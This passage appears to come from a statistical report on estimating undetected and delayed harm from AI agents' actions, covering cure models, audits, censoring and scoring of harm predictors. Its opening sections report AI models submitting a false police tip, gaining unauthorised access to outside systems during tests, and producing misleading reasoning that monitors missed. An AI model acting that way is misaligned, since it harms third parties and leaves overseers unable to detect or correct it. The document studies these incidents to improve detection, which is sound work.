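On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its developer, Anthropic, had set it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the tip, and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after it. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident"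 unacceptable.

The police had the false tip in their records the whole time but looked for it only after Anthropic told them about it. They found it marked as spam and never forwarded, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports. Because no investigator acted on the tip, whether it counts as harm depends on the log's definition of harm. If it does count, a log that closed after two months would have listed the action as harmless, and so would a log of any length if Anthropic had not looked.

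The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. The company judged that the cases it had "identified to date" had minimal real-world impact. That judgment covers only the cases it found, and their number isn't enough to calculate d, because nobody knows how many others there were. The 72 days isn't a reliable estimate of the usual delay either, because an average over found cases leaves out those that nobody ever finds.

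An earlier investigation took even longer to find one incident. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it had left out a set of relevant transcripts, which the company found only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and a Claude model reviewed those. This scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe.

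Finding all four again is encouraging but weak evidence about d. A scan that catches each incident with probability 0.47 would catch all four about 5% of the time. The company also designed the wider scan after it knew about all four, so they may have been easier to find than incidents the company didn't know about.

Detection can also fail specifically for the worst cases. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the incident that concerned the company most, because the reasoning was misleading, though they caught the others. The average d can therefore be high even when d for serious harm is low.

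### Auditing a random sample

To estimate d, the company can investigate a random sample of silent actions much more thoroughly than usual. Suppose the curve in the running example has levelled off at 0.85, with 150 recorded harms and 850 silent actions. An audit of 200 silent actions finds that 35 caused harm. At that rate, the 850 silent actions include about 149 unnoticed harms, so d is 150 / (150 + 149), or about 0.50, and π is about 0.70. The 95% interval for π among these 1,000 actions is about 0.66 to 0.74.

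The company must draw the sample from a complete list of actions. A list can easily have gaps, as it did when the search left out the January transcripts, and an audit based on that list could not have found that incident. The auditors also need evidence other than the agent's own account of what it did.

Auditors also miss some harms. If they find only 80% of the harms in their sample, the estimate of π is 0.73, which is still too high but much closer to the true value than 0.85. The company could measure their detection rate by slipping some actions it already knows were harmful into the sample and counting how many the auditors catch.

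A careful agent requires a much larger audit. If 1% of 1,000 actions are harmful and people notice half of the harms, the log contains five recorded harms and five hidden ones among the 995 actions with no recorded harm. An audit of 200 of those actions would miss all five about a third of the time. The company could then rule out only totals of about 14 or more hidden harms, so d could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. The company would learn more from the same effort if it audited riskier actions more often and weighted the results to correct for this.

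An audit can't replace follow-up, because it only estimates how many actions have already caused harm that nobody noticed. At six months, that is 95 of the 905 silent actions, and another 110 will cause harm later. If a careful code review also finds faults that haven't yet done any damage, the auditors should count them separately, since counting them as unnoticed harm would make d look too low.

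### Harm that people report late

Some harms reach the log weeks or months after they happen. Suppose every harm in the running example is reported, after an exponentially distributed delay that averages two months. The table compares this with a log in which half of the harms are reported immediately and the rest are never reported.

| Months since the action | Harms that have occurred | Recorded, if reports are late | Recorded, if half are never noticed |
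|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 190 | 142 | 95 |
| 12 | 259 | 239 | 130 |
| 24 | 295 | 292 | 147 |
| Eventually | 300 | 300 | 150 |

Late reports raise the plateau at six months from 0.81 to 0.86, but the error almost disappears within two years.

Their effect on a fitted curve depends on which date the analyst uses. If the analyst uses the date of the report, 61 harms fall in the first three months and 81 in the next three. Harm seems to be becoming more frequent, so the best-fitting exponential model has no safe actions. If the analyst uses the date the harm occurred, the counts are 105 and 37, because many recent harms have not been reported yet. Harm then seems to be declining quickly, and the light-tailed correction described earlier gives a π of 0.84. The true π is 0.70 in both cases.

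Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays*, correct for this by modelling both delays at once. In their setting, nobody knows that an event has happened until the report arrives, and the report then reveals when it happened. If an action causes harm at time z and the report comes at time y, it contributes f₁(z)f₂(y − z) to the likelihood, where f₁ is the density of the time to harm and f₂ the density of the reporting delay. An action that is still silent at time y contributes

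S₁(y) + ∫₀^y f₁(t)S₂(y − t)dt.

The first term is the probability that no harm has occurred yet. The integral is the probability that harm occurred at some earlier time t and its report has taken longer than y − t. This model has no cured group, but setting S₁ to π + (1 − π)S_u and f₁ to (1 − π)f_u adds one. At six months in the running example, the two terms are 0.81 and 0.05. Because 48 of the 858 silent actions have already caused harm, a silent action has an 82% chance of never causing harm, compared with 86% under the standard formula.

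The integral is often hard to calculate, so Shikuri and Fujisawa use a version of the EM algorithm that fills in the missing dates by simulation. For each silent case, the algorithm draws a possible event time t from the current estimate of f₁. If t is later than y, the case counts as having had no event yet. If t is earlier, the algorithm keeps it with probability S₂(y − t), the chance that the report would still be outstanding, and otherwise draws again. It then fits the two delay curves to the completed records and repeats the process.

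This works in large samples if follow-up has no fixed end. A short study needs stronger assumptions, and the proposed remedy is to borrow estimates from an older group with longer records. The older group's data show how risk changes over time and how quickly harm is reported, and the new group's data show only how the features affect risk.

The researchers tested this on simulated data and on the records of 929 colon cancer patients, in which they treated a relapse as hidden until the patient died. The table gives the prediction error (lower is better) for the shortest study period they tried, which for the cancer data was a quarter of the median observation time.

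| Method | Simulated, slow reports | Simulated, fast reports | Colon cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New group only, delays ignored | 0.407 | 0.264 | 0.298 |
| New group only, delays modelled | 0.342 | 0.199 | 0.289 |
| Borrowing, delays ignored | 0.221 | 0.143 | 0.320 |
| Borrowing, delays modelled | 0.179 | 0.140 | 0.276 |

In the simulations, most of the improvement came from borrowing. When reports arrived quickly, correcting for delays added almost nothing once the model used borrowing. On the cancer records, borrowing made the predictions worse unless the model also allowed for reporting delays. When the study period was four times as long, all four methods were about equally accurate on those records.

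The correction assumes that every harm is eventually reported. If half are never reported, the reporting delay has its own "never" group and the data again determine only the product d(1 − π), so a company would still need an audit.

### When close monitoring ends

Many records combine a period of close monitoring with a later one in which the company hears about harm only if somebody complains. Such a mix may explain why Mudunkotuwa and colleagues found support for a cure model in the 48-patient transplant trial only after they cut off the data from passive monitoring.

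Passive monitoring can bias the estimate of π in either direction. If it misses harms but actions with no recorded harm still count as watched, the estimate is too high. Suppose the company in the running example notices every harm in the first six months and only 30% after that. The curve levels off at 0.78. Recorded harms also drop at month six from about 18 a month to 5 or 6, and a model fitted to these records would imply that harm had nearly stopped.

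The opposite happens if people who have had no trouble fall out of contact while those with problems still report them. If half of the never-harmful actions disappear from the log just after month six and every later harm is recorded, the curve levels off at 0.62. Each later harm is then a larger share of the actions still being followed, so the curve drops further.

The transplant result fits the second pattern better, because missed events would have flattened the end of the curve and made a cure model look more suitable. But chance is also a plausible explanation. The curve ended at 0.277, so at most 13 of the 48 patients were still under observation, and a single event in a group that small moves the curve noticeably.

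An analyst can avoid mixing the two periods by censoring every action on the day close monitoring ends, as the researchers did. This shortens the record, which in the running example would stop at six months.

### When watching stops because trouble is suspected

Like the Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard theory of cure models set out by Maller and colleagues assumes that the time when observation ends is independent of the time of the event. When the two are related, statisticians call the censoring dependent or informative.

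Customers who sense that something is wrong may move to another supplier and take their records with them. Suppose this happens at month three of the running example, when 118 actions have caused harm and 182 others will do so later. If half of those 182 drop out and no harmless ones do, the curve levels off at 0.78 instead of 0.70. The bias goes the other way if the company stops watching actions because they look safe, as when a reviewer closes the file on a sound code change. The remaining actions are then riskier than average, so the estimate of π is too low.

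The log can't show which of these has happened, because nobody sees what the missing actions did next. But the analyst can calculate limits on π by treating all of them first as harmful and then as harmless. With the 91 suspicious dropouts, π must be between 0.70 and 0.79 once harms have stopped. The range is narrow because few actions dropped out. If half of them had, it would be too wide to be useful. Recording why each observation ended takes little effort and at least shows the likely direction of the bias.

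### Code deleted before its fault can act

If a team deletes a suspicious code change, the fault in it can no longer cause harm. Statisticians call the deletion a competing event because it prevents the event of interest, here harm, from happening. Rahman and colleagues found that programmers often delete or rewrite agents' code.

Suppose teams delete code at a constant rate, after 12 months on average, whether or not it has a fault. A harmful action in the running example then has a two-in-three chance of causing harm before its code is deleted. Of the 1,000 actions, 200 cause harm and 800 never do, so the never-harmful share is 0.80. But if the analyst treats deletions as ordinary censoring, the Kaplan–Meier curve levels off at 0.70, the share of actions that would never cause harm if nobody deleted code.

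A company that wants to know how much harm to expect needs the 0.80 figure, which it can get by keeping deleted actions in the total and counting them as harmless after deletion. The 0.70 figure is better for comparing two agents, because an agent shouldn't get credit for working in a project that happens to delete code quickly. Maller and colleagues note that the mixture model extends naturally to several competing kinds of event.

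The figure of 0.70 depends on deletion being unrelated to faults, which is unlikely if programmers tend to remove bad code first. If they delete faulty code after 6 months on average, twice as fast as sound code, the curve levels off at 0.79. Deletion is then another form of dependent censoring, and it makes the agent's work look better than it was.

### Shared causes and changes of model

The theory also assumes that actions are independent, but many harms have a common cause. The four incidents that Anthropic described in September involved seven runs of its models. Four of the runs attacked the same target, and all seven took place in tests run by one outside partner, whose setup had mistakenly left internet access open. An analyst could count seven harmful actions, four incidents or one mistake in the setup.

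Clustering of this kind doesn't bias the estimate of π in a predictable direction, but it makes the estimate less certain than one would expect from the number of actions. It can also make the tests of follow-up give wrong results. If the ten harms that a record needs to pass the q_n test came from three faults, the amount of evidence is closer to three events, and 42% of records that are too short would have at least three. Counting faults instead of actions would be safer here.

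A change of model partway through the record predictably pulls the estimate of π towards the old model's value, so the combined record understates both improvements and declines. Suppose a log has 500 actions by an old model, followed for three years, and 500 by its successor, followed for six months. The delays are the same as before, but π is 0.70 for the old model and 0.90 for the new one. The combined curve uses both models for the first six months and only the old one after that, so it levels off at 0.76, below the true average of 0.80. If the new model is worse, with a π of 0.50, the curve levels off at 0.65, above the true average of 0.60.

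Each model needs its own curve because models can differ widely. In a simulated version of its most serious incident, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Those figures come from one artificial test, so they are not a guide to π in ordinary work.

Separate curves don't help if the company has also improved its monitoring. If d rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while π stays at 0.70, the plateau falls from 0.85 to 0.76, and the new model appears to cause 60% more harm than the old one. To compare the two fairly, the company would have to run its new monitors over the old model's actions, which is possible only if it has kept the transcripts.

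## Testing a predictor of harm while outcomes are still open

The estimates so far describe actions that an agent has already taken. A guardrail has to assess each action before the agent takes it, so it needs a probability of harm for that action. Someone then has to check whether those probabilities are accurate, and for slow harms most of the outcomes are still unknown.

### Guardrails that estimate the probability of harm

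In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed using an AI system with no goals of its own to predict harm. The guardrail described earlier builds on that idea. LawZero, the non-profit developing the system, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure works and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. The system withholds the answer because the risk of harm is too high.

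Published tests provide little evidence on whether such a 30% estimate would be accurate for slow harms. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compared several guardrails in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and the game ended in an explosion if the reward for any turn exceeded a limit. The most cautious guardrails prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action. Looser ones usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The researchers could detect these errors because they knew the true probabilities and every explosion was immediate. Xiong and colleagues tested their JANUS guard on delayed harm, but they compared its predictions with labels from a language model.

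The 2026 proposal by Bengio and colleagues is a mathematical argument, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) leaves the experiments that would test its assumptions to future work. The argument covers predictors that would hide harm in a coordinated way, but not errors caused by a lack of data, such as underestimating slow harms because the training records end too early. It also defines safety relative to the probabilities that ideal Bayesian reasoning would derive from the training data, which may differ from the true probabilities. With only a six-month log, even an ideal Bayesian estimate of π, the share of actions that will never cause harm, would depend heavily on the prior.

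The proposal also bars developers from choosing between versions of the predictor by how well each one forecast events after deployment, because that could favour a version that influences events to make its forecasts come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the match. Developers may add later outcomes to the training data for a future version. The rule also seems to allow comparing predictors on a fixed log of past actions that none of them influenced, which is the case considered here.

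### Why an early score favours the wrong predictor

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, so lower scores are better. In the running example, a predictor that gives every action a 0.30 chance of harm is right about eventual harm. Once all the harm has occurred, its score is

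0.30 × 0.70² + 0.70 × 0.30² = 0.210,

compared with 0.222 for a predictor that gives every action 0.19.

At six months, only 19% of the actions have caused harm. If the other 81% count as harmless, the first predictor scores 0.19 × 0.70² + 0.81 × 0.30² = 0.166 and the second scores 0.154, where lower is better. The company would therefore choose the second predictor, which is wrong about eventual harm. The first predictor scores better only after about ten months, when the share of actions that have caused harm passes 24.5%, halfway between the two predictions.

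### Asking for harm by a date

The simplest remedy is to ask for the probability of harm within six months and score only that. The right answer is then 0.19, and it gets the best score. Bengio and colleagues define a harmful event without a deadline, but designers describe the event in ordinary language and could add one. LawZero's sample question, whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, has a date on which anyone can check the answer.

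A predictor can also give probabilities for several dates, which is the remedy the third view recommends. The company can then score each probability when its date arrives. In the running example, the correct probabilities are 0.12 for three months, 0.19 for six and 0.26 for twelve.

A score tests predictions only up to its last date. A predictor based on the alternative values used earlier, a π of 0.50 and a mean delay of 12.5 months, would get the same six-month score as one based on the true values. But it would predict that 31% of actions cause harm within twelve months, while the true values give 26%. With 1,000 actions, the better predictor would get the better twelve-month score about 96% of the time, but the company would have to wait another six months for that score.

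The score also checks predictions only against recorded harm. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone records it. The two fit equally well while the records are correct, but every missed harm is evidence for the second theory. If people notice only half the harms in the running example, a predictor that gives 0.15 will eventually score 0.128, which is better than the correct predictor's 0.150. Waiting longer will not change this.

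### Weighting the outcomes that are known

Most logs contain actions of different ages. Suppose the company has watched half of its 1,000 actions for six months and the other half for only three, and wants to score predictions of harm within six months. It doesn't yet know the six-month outcome for 441 of the newer actions. If it counts them as harmless, the harm rate appears to be 15%. Leaving them out raises the apparent rate to 28%, because the newer actions that have already caused harm stay in. The correct rate is 19%, but with those 441 actions left out, a prediction of 0.30 would score better than one of 0.19.

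Censoring weights correct for this by giving extra weight to actions with known outcomes, so that they also represent those without. G(t) is the fraction of actions that the company would still be watching at time t if none had caused harm. In *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025), an action that caused harm at time t, before the scoring date t*, gets a weight of 1/G(t). An action that is still being watched at t* and has caused no harm gets 1/G(t*), and one that the company stopped watching earlier, before seeing any harm, gets zero.

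| Record | Actions | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the first three months | 118 | 1 | 118 |
| Harm in the next three months | 36 | 2 | 72 |
| Silent for six months | 405 | 2 | 810 |
| Silent, watched for only three months | 441 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted harms add up to 190 in 1,000, which is the correct 19%. Multiplying each squared error by its weight and averaging over all 1,000 actions produces a score of 0.154 for the predictor that gives 0.19 and 0.166 for the one that gives 0.30. The company would have got the same scores if it had watched every action for six months.

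The weights work only up to the end of follow-up, τ. Nobody has watched any action in this log for two years, so G(24) is zero and the weight for a two-year prediction would be one divided by zero. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) shows that no score based on the record can distinguish forecasts that differ only after τ, so a different formula would not solve the problem. The scores also become erratic close to τ. If the company had watched only 20 of its 1,000 actions for two years, each would count 50 times, and a single harm in month 23 would move the estimated two-year rate by five percentage points.

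On the first view, these weights are appropriate once follow-up has lasted longer than the slowest harm takes to occur. Harm by τ is then the same as eventual harm, and the predictor that gives 0.30 scores better. Until then, the company should wait to judge eventual harm. The score can't be used to test whether any harm takes longer than τ, and the company may have replaced the agent by the time the score is available.

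The same idea could help with actions that the guardrail blocks, which otherwise have no outcomes. The company could let a random one in twenty go ahead and count each of those twenty times. That would be reasonable for minor faults in code but reckless for anything dangerous.

### When the missing outcomes may differ from the known ones

Censoring weights assume that observation ends for reasons unrelated to harm. Suppose the 441 silent actions dropped out at three months because customers cancelled their contracts. Anywhere from none to all of them may have caused harm by month six, so the true six-month rate is between 15% and 59%. The predictor that gives 0.19 could be better by as much as 0.020 or worse by as much as 0.077, and we can't tell from the log which predictor is better. If only 50 silent actions had dropped out, it would be better however many of them caused harm.

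*Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (Komiyama and Matsuda, 2026) derives limits of this kind for predictions over a whole period, comparing the predictors on the same possible outcomes. Calculating a range for each predictor's score separately and then subtracting would give a much wider range here, from 0.196 ahead to 0.253 behind, because it combines cases that cannot both occur. In three applications, the data alone supported the usual ranking of models only for mortgage prepayments, which had little censoring.

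A company may have to choose a predictor for a new agent before it has any outcomes. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, address this problem for hospitals. They take outcomes from an earlier group of patients and assume that the odds of survival in the new group differ from the earlier group's by no more than a stated factor. They then choose one of the two models, or defer the choice if the evidence is inconclusive.

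In the running example, this method would start from the old agent's 19% rate of harm within six months. If the new agent's odds of harm are within about 20% of the old agent's, its rate is between 16% and 22%, and the prediction of 0.19 beats the prediction of 0.30. If the odds could be more than 39% higher, the verdict is to defer. The data can't show how large a change to allow, so the company would have to judge how different the new agent is.

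In three retrospective medical comparisons, none of the method's verdicts on either model contradicted the estimate from outcomes observed later. But the method's confidence ranges were too narrow in some simulations. When 70% of the earlier records were censored, ranges meant to contain the true value at least 95% of the time did so only 79% to 86% of the time.

### Filling in the missing outcomes with a cure model

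To test predictions of eventual harm without waiting to see whether it occurs, supporters of the second view can fit a mixture cure model to the log and use its probabilities in place of the missing outcomes. Medical statisticians do this to test how well a marker, such as tumour size, separates cured patients from the rest.

The usual measure is the ROC curve. For every cut-off, it shows what share of harmful actions a predictor would flag and what share of never-harmful ones it would flag by mistake. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the ranking score reported earlier for the neural cure models. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action ranks above a randomly chosen never-harmful one. Calculating the AUC requires knowing which actions are never harmful.

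Amico, Van Keilegom and Han (2021), in *Assessing cure status prediction from survival data using receiver operating characteristic curves*, handle open outcomes by giving each patient a weight for being cured. A patient who has had the event gets 0, and one still event-free after the last recorded event gets 1. A patient censored earlier gets the cure model's probability of being cured, given how long they have been event-free. Each patient then counts toward the curve as cured by that weight and as uncured by the remainder.

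In simulations with 250 patients, the method did almost as well as an analysis using everyone's true status when the cure model had to supply a probability for only about 5% of patients. Its errors grew as that share rose, especially if the cure model used the wrong features for the delays. Even then, it gave better AUC estimates than a standard method that ignores the cured group.

Amico and colleagues also applied it to 753 women with breast cancer, of whom 89.5% were censored. The AUC for tumour size and hormone-receptor status was 0.78 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.87). Only 133 women were still under observation after the last death, so the status of about 72% of the women came from the model.

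The rule about the last event resembles the one described earlier for Cox cure models, and it can fail badly in a short log. If the company watches all 1,000 actions for exactly six months, all 810 silent actions outlast the last harm, so the rule counts them as never harmful and repeats the original mistake. Amico and colleagues recommend the rule only when follow-up continues well past the last event. Without the rule, the cure model would give each silent action in the running example a 14% chance of being harmful, if its π and delay curve are right.

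*A Support vector machine-based mixture cure model* describes a slightly different way to fill in the outcomes. The method still takes probabilities from a fitted cure model, then uses them to draw a status at random for each censored person, calculates the ROC curve, and averages over 500 such draws.

### How the test becomes circular

When open outcomes are filled in, a predictor can score well just by agreeing with the cure model. The table shows scores for three predictors on the six-month log, in which 190 actions have caused harm and the other 810 have no recorded harm so far. Each row uses a different assumption to fill in those 810 outcomes.

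| Assumption about silent actions | Total harms after filling in | Predictor gives 0.19 | Predictor gives 0.30 | Predictor gives 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are never harmful | 190 | **0.154** | 0.166 | 0.250 |
| π = 0.70, mean delay 6 months | 300 | 0.222 | **0.210** | 0.250 |
| π = 0.50, mean delay 12.5 months | 500 | 0.346 | 0.290 | **0.250** |

In each row, the predictor that uses the row's assumption gets the best score, shown in bold. Once the EM algorithm has finished fitting a cure model, the known harms and the weights of the silent actions add up to the number of harmful actions the model predicts. A predictor that repeats the model's ever-harmful probability therefore gets the best score, even if the model is wrong.

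Circularity can also make a predictor seem able to pick out harmful actions when it can't. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions on frequently run code and 1,000 on rarely run code, 30% of each group eventually cause harm, but the delays average 6 and 24 months. The type of code is therefore unrelated to whether an action ever causes harm, and a predictor that uses only this feature has a true AUC of 0.50. If the cure model wrongly assumes the same delays for both types, then after six months it estimates the probability of ever causing harm as about 0.34 for actions on frequently run code and 0.12 for the others. Using that model to fill in the open outcomes gives the predictor an AUC of 0.66, which is slightly further from the true value than the 0.64 from counting every action with no harm so far as harmless. Testing on a separate set of actions would not help, because the same cure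 model would fill in their outcomes too.

Jonkers and colleagues found a related problem in simulations where they knew the true forecast. Several scoring methods that recalculate their weights from the forecast under test ranked the true forecast second in some settings, and last of five in a setting where the rival forecasts were designed to exploit this recalculation. Methods whose weights did not depend on the forecast under test always ranked the true one first.

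Using the same weights for every predictor works for censoring because the log contains evidence about when observation ends. Equal treatment isn't enough when outcomes are filled in, because the log has no evidence about harm after τ. Each row of the table treats all three predictors alike and still favours the one that agrees with the cure model.

An analyst can at least repeat the test with cure models that make different assumptions about the delays. If the ranking changes, as it does here, it depends on those assumptions. The filled-in outcomes can't show which assumptions are right. The harms recorded over the next few months are better evidence, as in the earlier check on fitted curves.
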